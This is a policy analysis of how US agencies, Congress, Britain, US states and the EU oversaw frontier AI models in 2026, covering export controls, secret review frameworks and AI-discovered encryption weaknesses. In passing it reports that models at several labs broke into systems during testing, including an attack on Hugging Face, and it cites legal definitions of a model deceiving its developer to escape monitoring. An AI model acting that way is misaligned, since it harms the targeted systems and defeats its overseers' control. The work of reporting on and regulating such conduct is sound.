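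Officials had a reasonable argument for pausing Sol's release. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. A general launch would therefore have given anyone access to abilities close to those Anthropic had withheld in April, subject only to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the highest risk level in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. The company conceded that such risk thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

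OpenAI accepted the preview as the fastest route to a general release, but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, was more concerned that the administration was making the decisions, company by company. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said.

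The delay lasted thirteen days. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). A delay this short is acceptable if the testing found something, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown that it did.

Restricting the preview to about 20 outside customers vetted by officials also did not limit OpenAI's own use of Sol. During the preview, the company was running the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Sol was one of the models used in them.

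The government continued to approve customer lists after Sol's release. In July CNBC reported that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### What Congress could learn about the decision

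On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions from Liccardo, a California Democrat, and his colleagues Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu. They asked which technical evaluations had come before the decision, who had carried them out, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested those models by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they had given the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

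The members wanted a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy was a poor reason for not answering.

Senators with oversight roles knew little more. Four days after the shutdown, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning behind it. Angus King, an independent from Maine, had not seen a full justification and was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

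Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came closest to explaining the decision publicly at a House hearing on July 14, after the department had lifted the controls. He said officials had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licences.

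When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. The members could not tell which without seeing the evaluation.

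Kessler's best defence is that "is informed" letters exist to let the government move quickly. He also couldn't describe a working bypass at a public hearing. Neither point explains why senators on the relevant committees had not received a private briefing.

This gap in knowledge existed mainly because legislators lacked the government's analysis of Fable 5. Like everyone else, they could have tried the model between June 9 and June 12, but testing it would not have shown them why an official decided to restrict it. Amazon knew the technique, Anthropic had seen a demonstration and Commerce had an evaluation, while most members of Congress had press reports and Anthropic's blog posts.

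Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order does not authorise mandatory approval, but export controls give companies a strong reason to come forward voluntarily. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler described the June controls as a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

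### August: a review process the public cannot read

Trump had given agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the review. On August 4 the White House discussed the resulting framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* noted that only participating companies would know the details.

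Officials also had a new reason for a review. That week Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose a break-in by one of its models during testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, partly agreed. He told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

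Chilson's distinction is a good one. Publishing a test could help developers game it and might reveal which attacks the government fears. An enemy would seem to gain much less from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the final decision or how a company can appeal. The argument that the rules are still changing is also weak, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them.

Secrecy also affects competition, because the largest developers can plan launches around the rules, while a small developer that was not at the meeting hasn't seen them. Nolan reports that critics fear Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". The administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which would make the problem worse because many more developers release them.

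A Semafor columnist agreed that secret approval methods do not inspire confidence, comparing them with secret safety tests for cars, but he offered a less suspicious explanation. He thought the government had little to hide yet, because nobody had worked out how to evaluate these models properly. If he was right, publishing the framework would have been embarrassing rather than dangerous, and outside experts could have helped improve it.

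### September: AISI has to wait

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and Bloomberg, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said, more briefly, "because they're American companies". The security argument has merit, because a new model may reveal flaws in software that the US government uses, and each additional tester adds people who could learn of those flaws, or leak them, before agencies have fixed them.

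But British hospitals, banks and ministries use much of the same software. If American agencies spend a month fixing flaws while AISI waits, Britain stays exposed for that month to any attacker with a comparable model. The two governments could reduce this risk by testing at the same time and agreeing to keep unpatched flaws private.

The official also said it was "our policy with every new frontier model" for American review to come first. Testers may previously have got access in that order, but AISI still had time to test models before launch, as it did with Fable 5.

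Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, and announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model while it worked with the government to add domestic and international partners. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. Britain had little to bargain with, because companies had let AISI test their models voluntarily since it was set up in 2023 and could stop doing so.

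How much the public loses depends on how long AISI waits. If US agencies finish quickly and AISI still gets a few weeks before launch, its findings will be slightly late. If a company releases its model as soon as the US review ends, customers will have it before AISI has tested it. With a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, AISI could wait as long as the restriction lasts, and outsiders can't test the model themselves in the meantime.

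American testing doesn't replace what AISI publishes. AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview, but the NSA's benchmark is classified, and the June order lets agencies decide which researchers see the results. METR also publishes summaries, but it focuses on autonomous work rather than attacks on networks. Without AISI's results, a legislator would have to rely largely on the developer's own system card to judge a model's hacking ability.

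Having fewer testers may also mean that more problems are missed. Government agencies, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had all tested Fable 5 before its release. Whether or not the bypass that led Commerce to act was serious, officials learned of it from another group, Amazon's researchers.

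## The encryption weaknesses reported privately to US security agencies

The June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which new models the government should review for hacking ability. That summer, AI companies began telling the agency privately that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind cryptography, the methods that keep messages secret and show who sent them. The government first mentioned the resulting discoveries in public on December 2, and by December 7 it had not named the affected algorithms.

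### From private talks to a joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI about their progress: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public had one sign of this ability at the time. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. People who read the paper therefore knew that AI was getting good at code-breaking, but not that it had found, or would soon find, weaknesses in the cryptography they relied on.

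| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies begin private talks with the NSA and CAISI | Nothing about the talks |
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes its results on HAWK and AES | AI can find weaknesses in some cryptography, none of it in use |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly stop research on code-breaking | Nothing about the pauses |
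| November 30 | Anthropic publishes papers on lattice cryptography; the press reports a pause at OpenAI | A theoretical attack on newer methods exists |
| December 2 | US agencies issue two notices; eight technology companies support them | AI companies have found something that affects cryptography in use |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | Unreleased models at both companies were involved |
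| December 6 | The press reports that the NSA wants new limits on such research | Officials may be restricting the work |
| December 8 | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause | The two accounts conflict |

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI is the fullest account from people who know the findings. Researchers at the two companies separately discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They were keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

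Without those dates, outsiders can only estimate how long the agencies knew before the public did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a source as saying that a pause at Anthropic had set the company back nearly two months. The pause would then have begun around the second week of October. If the company's reports to the government led to the pause, officials knew about the progress at least seven weeks before the first public notice. By VandeHei's account they knew earlier, though the first talks may have been about general progress rather than a specific weakness.

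### The published lattice papers and the undisclosed findings

Many people confused the undisclosed findings with the papers Anthropic had published two days before the government's notices. Those papers concern lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about lattices seem to be very hard even for a quantum computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, has therefore used lattices in its new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

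Anthropic's model found a theoretical attack on this kind of cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company shared the work with the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

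The undisclosed findings concern other algorithms, which people use now. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the findings merely weaken the mathematical assumptions behind those algorithms or break them completely. The companies have said only that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

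On December 2 nobody had yet drawn this distinction officially. Matishak and Martin found it unclear that day whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's papers. The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural and left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance, which suggested that they were not. The confusion mattered because the lattice papers are a reason to have slightly less confidence in the new standards, while the undisclosed findings are a reason to adopt them sooner. Someone who mixed them up could have wrongly concluded that the government was urging a faster move to algorithms that AI had just broken.

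Outside cryptographers can also check the lattice papers but not the undisclosed findings. In July, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explained what checking involves. If an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers secret keys. Subtler improvements are harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Cryptographers have neither code nor a theorem for the undisclosed findings.

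In April, Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unpatched software flaws so that it could later show when it had written them. The joint statement contained no such hash. Including one would have let the companies prove afterwards what they knew in December, though not that the findings were correct.

### "Significant" but not "immediate and widespread"

Officials and companies described the same findings in noticeably different words.

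| Who | How serious | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, December 2 | Part of "a significant threat" that also includes quantum computers | "some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, December 2 | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Some deployed cryptography |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | No immediate threat | Algorithms in use, other than the lattice-based ones |
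| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the first two descriptions. The NSA wrote that the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" presented a significant threat, according to the fuller passage quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The Rupture Brief took the NSA to be calling the discoveries alone a significant threat, which is a stronger claim. The NSA was also addressing the owners of national security systems, who protect information that must stay secret for decades, so a danger can be significant for them without being immediate for everyone else.

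The two notices are therefore compatible, but the reassurances cover less than they seem to. A threat could be immediate without being widespread, for instance if only a rich government could afford the attack and used it on a few targets. The companies also ruled out an immediate threat only to "the public" and did not mention embassies or armies. Perhaps nobody chose the words that carefully, but readers had little other information, so they examined every phrase.

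The NSA's technical guidance led to more speculation. The agency told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods that were not approved for government use, including some that secure websites, sign software and support cryptocurrencies. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the choice of algorithms that someone might have found a way to break common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Web encryption relies mainly on elliptic curves and RSA. But Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not describe any of the listed methods as broken. None were approved for national security systems, so the NSA might have listed them even if no one had found a new attack.

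Other experts also posted about the issue, and a company's head of security could have found support for almost any response in what they wrote. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that researchers had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the issue a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

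*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On the day of the joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner authorised a payment. The question that mattered most to bitcoin's owners was whether the findings affected those signatures, but the reassurance did not answer it, and neither the government nor the companies would say.

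Some of the alarm predated the notices. Caputo and colleagues describe earlier rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Partial disclosure gave these rumours official support without providing the facts to correct them. By Saturday a US official felt the need to say that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not have to hoard food.

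The notices also had some of the effect officials wanted. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Organisations with strong security teams could act despite the secrecy about the details, but it was a bigger problem for those that had to decide what to replace first.

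### Britain, the technology companies and Congress

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He also confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in use other than the lattice-based ones.

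Whitehouse's statement is the best confirmation from outside the United States, because he does not work for a company that sells AI models. It isn't fully independent, since his information came through the NSA, which works closely with the British intelligence agency his centre belongs to. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the result.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster migration on December 2. They did so after private briefings, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Soghoian understands that some academic experts also know the findings but have sworn to keep them secret, and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

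No known public record shows that anyone briefed Congress on the findings before December 2. VandeHei, Caputo and colleagues, and Reuters all reconstructed parts of the story without mentioning such a briefing. This is weak evidence that none took place, because members of the congressional intelligence committees could have heard about the findings in an unannounced classified session. US law requires the executive branch to keep those committees informed of intelligence activities, though it is debatable whether a company's report about a mathematical weakness counts as one.

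The notices were probably the first official word most members received. On December 1, a House subcommittee heard Terence Tao testify about AI and mathematics, one day before the agencies announced how AI mathematics had affected cryptography. Legislators can't ask for a briefing on a finding they don't know exists. In April, by contrast, House Homeland Security staff could ask Anthropic about Mythos Preview because the company had already announced it.

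Congress had practical reasons to want to know earlier, because it sets the budgets for replacing federal agencies' encryption and oversees the NSA, which was by then considering rules for private research.

### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

The usual rules for disclosing software flaws, including the 90-day silence that Anthropic followed for Mythos Preview's discoveries, are meant for flaws that maintainers can patch. A mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every program that uses it, even if the program is written correctly. The only full remedy is to switch to a different algorithm, which both ends of a connection must support. Changing a bank's servers isn't enough if its cash machines or its customers' phones support only the old one. Some equipment has its cryptography built into chips, and the NSA warned of "costly hardware replacement" for organisations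 that keep buying products without post-quantum protection.

Governments therefore plan such changes over years. An executive order from June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must switch the methods that protect encryption keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an organisation's readiness should be measured by how easily it can swap algorithms, rather than by its faith in any one of them. The lattice papers support this view, because the replacements might one day need replacing too.

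Even a complete switch cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later. If a spy records a diplomat's message in 2026 and learns to break its encryption in 2032, the diplomat's new software won't help. Signatures don't carry the same risk, because someone who learns to forge them in 2032 can't use them to log in to a bank in 2026. That is a good reason to replace encryption keys before signature keys.

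The switch is more urgent the more the weakness reduces the work an attacker must do. Suppose an algorithm's designers believed that breaking it would take 2^128 steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a mathematician finds an attack that takes 2^100 steps, cryptographers may call the algorithm broken, although the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. If a later improvement cuts the work to 2^80 steps, the machine would need about two weeks.

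These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what the companies found. They show how a weakness can be serious without threatening anyone today, and why experts worry about the next improvement. The official statements are too vague to show how close to practical the findings are, and that matters because a system's owner would respond very differently to an attack that takes 40,000 years than to one that takes two weeks.

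### How much should the companies and agencies have said?

The case for withholding the method is strong. Publishing an attack on a widely used algorithm would harm everyone who had not finished migrating to another, which will take some organisations most of a decade. It would also help anyone who has recorded encrypted messages to decrypt them. By contrast, publishing a software flaw after a patch exists mainly harms people who fail to update.

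The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker but still reasonable. A rival that knows where a weakness lies can direct its own models and mathematicians at the right problem, and knowing that someone has succeeded makes the effort look worthwhile. The December 2 announcement already gave away part of this information, but naming the algorithm would narrow the search further.

Soghoian, a security expert, argues for disclosing more because he worries about a rushed replacement of encryption across the economy, like the preparations for the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried upgrades cost more and can take important systems offline. If organisations know which algorithm is weak, they can start with the systems that use it instead of having to replace everything at once or guess.

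NIST was the obvious body to give this advice, but its only statement, posted late on December 3, named no algorithms. It expressed confidence in NIST's post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Soghoian points out that NIST did so after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice work, and did not seem to address the private findings. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it rather than the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

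The best course was probably to withhold the method but publish more about severity. Without telling a rival how the attack works, the agencies could have said whether anyone could carry it out today, roughly how far the security margin had fallen, and which systems to replace first. Whether to name the algorithm is harder to judge, but keeping it secret became less useful once Valsorda and Schneier had publicly pointed to elliptic curves. Capable foreign agencies read public blogs, but a small hospital may not, so it would be more likely to miss the warning.

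If those guesses are wrong, official silence may still be useful because it misleads rivals. But it also misleads defenders, who have less capacity than rivals to investigate several possibilities.

### The reported pause and the NSA's denial

On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On December 3, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped such work at the NSA's request. Sources told Reuters that Google, too, had almost halted its cryptography research in November. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration but thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

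Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering going further. Under its proposals, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get a "first look" at any significant findings. Companies would also limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

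On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This does not settle whether it asked for a pause, because an agency could ask companies to stop one kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. A private request can also leave no public document for either side to cite.

Several news organisations reported the pause, but they relied on anonymous sources and may have spoken to some of the same people. The companies' public statements are consistent with the reports but do not confirm them. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide for itself "who sees what when" in this field. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in the joint statement that they were adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, to stop them from helping to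 develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies were therefore probably restricting this work in consultation with officials. It remains disputed whether the NSA asked them to halt it.

Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, although it had supposedly paused research in October. It may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may have covered only algorithms in use. Outsiders can't tell how broad the pause was.

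Officials had a serious reason to want the research stopped. VandeHei reports that some feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. If the research stopped, there would be no new results to steal.

The main objection is that other people can discover the same mathematics. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third group with a comparable model might well find the weaknesses too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that also held for code-breaking, a pause of nearly two months would use up about two-thirds of the lead. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026)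 reports that industry figures and independent experts also think the proposed controls would harm national security.

A long pause would also leave the new standards less well tested. Cryptographers trust an algorithm after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. In July, a comment quoted by Willison (2026) called the move to post-quantum algorithms the perfect time for a powerful new way of testing them in public, because researchers could find bad designs before the world depended on them. For example, Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it. A pause of a few weeks to secure existing results is easy to defend, but one lasting through the migration would stop American companies from testing the replacements while everyone was installing them.

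VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and he likens this to a secret regulatory regime while praising it as smart and proactive. Some of these may be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose restrictions became public in June. If there were others, nobody has named them or explained what legal power officials used. VandeHei thinks the NSA's role almost certainly helps explain why President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who oversees the agency as director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. In a statement on December 5, Clayton wrote that the companies had committed to act responsibly in the White House Accord, their voluntary agreement with the administration. He separately called their cooperation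 with the government essential to national security.

### The NSA's conflict between exploiting and fixing weaknesses

A "first look" would tell the NSA about new weaknesses early, and the agency has conflicting interests in them. It defends American systems, so it should want people to stop using a weak algorithm, but it also breaks codes, so it benefits if its targets keep using that algorithm. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to weaken commercial encryption, which is one reason many cryptographers doubt the agency's advice.

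Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and outsiders know little about what its mathematicians have discovered since the Second World War. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he knew only what Britain knew or what the NSA had told it, and the NSA would have good reason not to disclose the result if it already had it.

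In December the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and urged the owners of sensitive systems to move to stronger cryptography immediately. This is some evidence of good faith, since an agency that cared only about spying would have preferred to stay silent. Still, the warning came at least several weeks after the private reports, and nobody outside government can tell how much of that time officials spent protecting systems and how much, if any, they spent using the findings.

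The US government handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from several departments. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger to users of the affected product, then decide whether to tell the vendor. The charter generally favours disclosure, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and Soghoian thinks the process is biased toward secrecy.

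The process suits mathematical weaknesses badly, because telling the vendor works only if a vendor can write a patch. For a public algorithm, the board would have to decide when to warn the world and how much to reveal. The public does not know whether the board considered the 2026 findings. If the companies insisted on disclosure, the government may have had less freedom to keep the weaknesses for itself than it would with a flaw its own staff found.

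An earlier secret of this kind lasted more than a decade. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 its designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers, and had strengthened DES against it. The NSA already knew of the technique and persuaded IBM to keep it secret. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and were surprised by how well DES resisted it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that this resistance was deliberate. He wrote that publishing the design principles would have revealed the technique and weakened America's competitive advantage in cryptography.

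This arrangement gave DES users a stronger cipher without their having to know the reason, but it didn't help people who used other ciphers. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, turned out to be very vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, and its designers might have avoided the problem if they had known about it. Secrecy also damaged trust. For years outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in the parts of DES whose design nobody would explain, when IBM had in fact chosen them partly to resist the secret attack. Critics were right, however, that the NSA had pushed for a short key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key.

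IBM could fix DES quietly because nobody was using it yet. The algorithms in the 2026 case are already in use around the world, so the owners of the affected systems would have to be told to replace them. IBM and the NSA kept their secret for about 16 years, when few people outside governments studied ciphers. In 2026 two competing companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so the government probably can't count on secrecy lasting until agencies finish migrating in 2035.

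## California, New York and European rules on models used only inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have reported the encryption weaknesses to US agencies voluntarily. No general federal law requires a company to tell anyone about a model it has not released. California law requires it, New York law will from January 1, 2027, and European Union law probably does. Most reports under these laws go to regulators in confidence, so legislators and voters see little of their contents.

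### The 2023 federal order on large training runs

The federal government had a reporting rule for about 15 months. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports covered the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

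The reporting duty began with training, so it applied whether or not the company released the model. The reports went to the executive branch, and the order gave Congress and the public no right to see them. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The review that Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary, though a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make some government access mandatory.

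### California: public reports at release, confidential ones on internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

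Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Readers can learn a company's procedures from the framework, but not which models the company has.

A company must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Releasing a model to a limited group therefore seems to count as deploying it. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, so the law probably required Anthropic to publish much of the system card's content. Some partners had the model weeks before the card was published, which the law allows if they were mainly testing the model.

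A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The office may forward reports of safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries, so state legislators may never see one.

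An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. Legislators dropped that provision to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

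Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

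California considered the attack on Hugging Face to be below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's defenders can reply that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, but acknowledges that California still needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

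### New York: a similar law with a few stronger duties

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it. She signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's law, including both thresholds, the public report at deployment and the confidential summaries of internal use.

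New York adds a register of large developers. A large developer must file a statement of its identity, owners and contacts with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The office publishes a list of these developers, but they do not have to list their models. Large developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, and they need the office's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than quarterly.

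The New York office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, which could include legislators. From January 2028 it must also send legislative leaders an annual report, with anonymised information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to safety. It can adopt further reporting rules without a new law.

New York's act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company could avoid it by keeping an internal model out of its New York offices. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

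These state laws may not last. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency that wanted to keep a model secret might be able to do so through its contract with the developer.

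### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could impose fines a year later.

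A code of practice explains in more detail how companies can comply. It applies only to companies that sign it, which Meta refused to do in 2025. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a framework describing their procedures. For each model they place on the market, they also submit a detailed report on its abilities and tests. This report must cover how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, according to Charnock and colleagues. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they never release the model involved.

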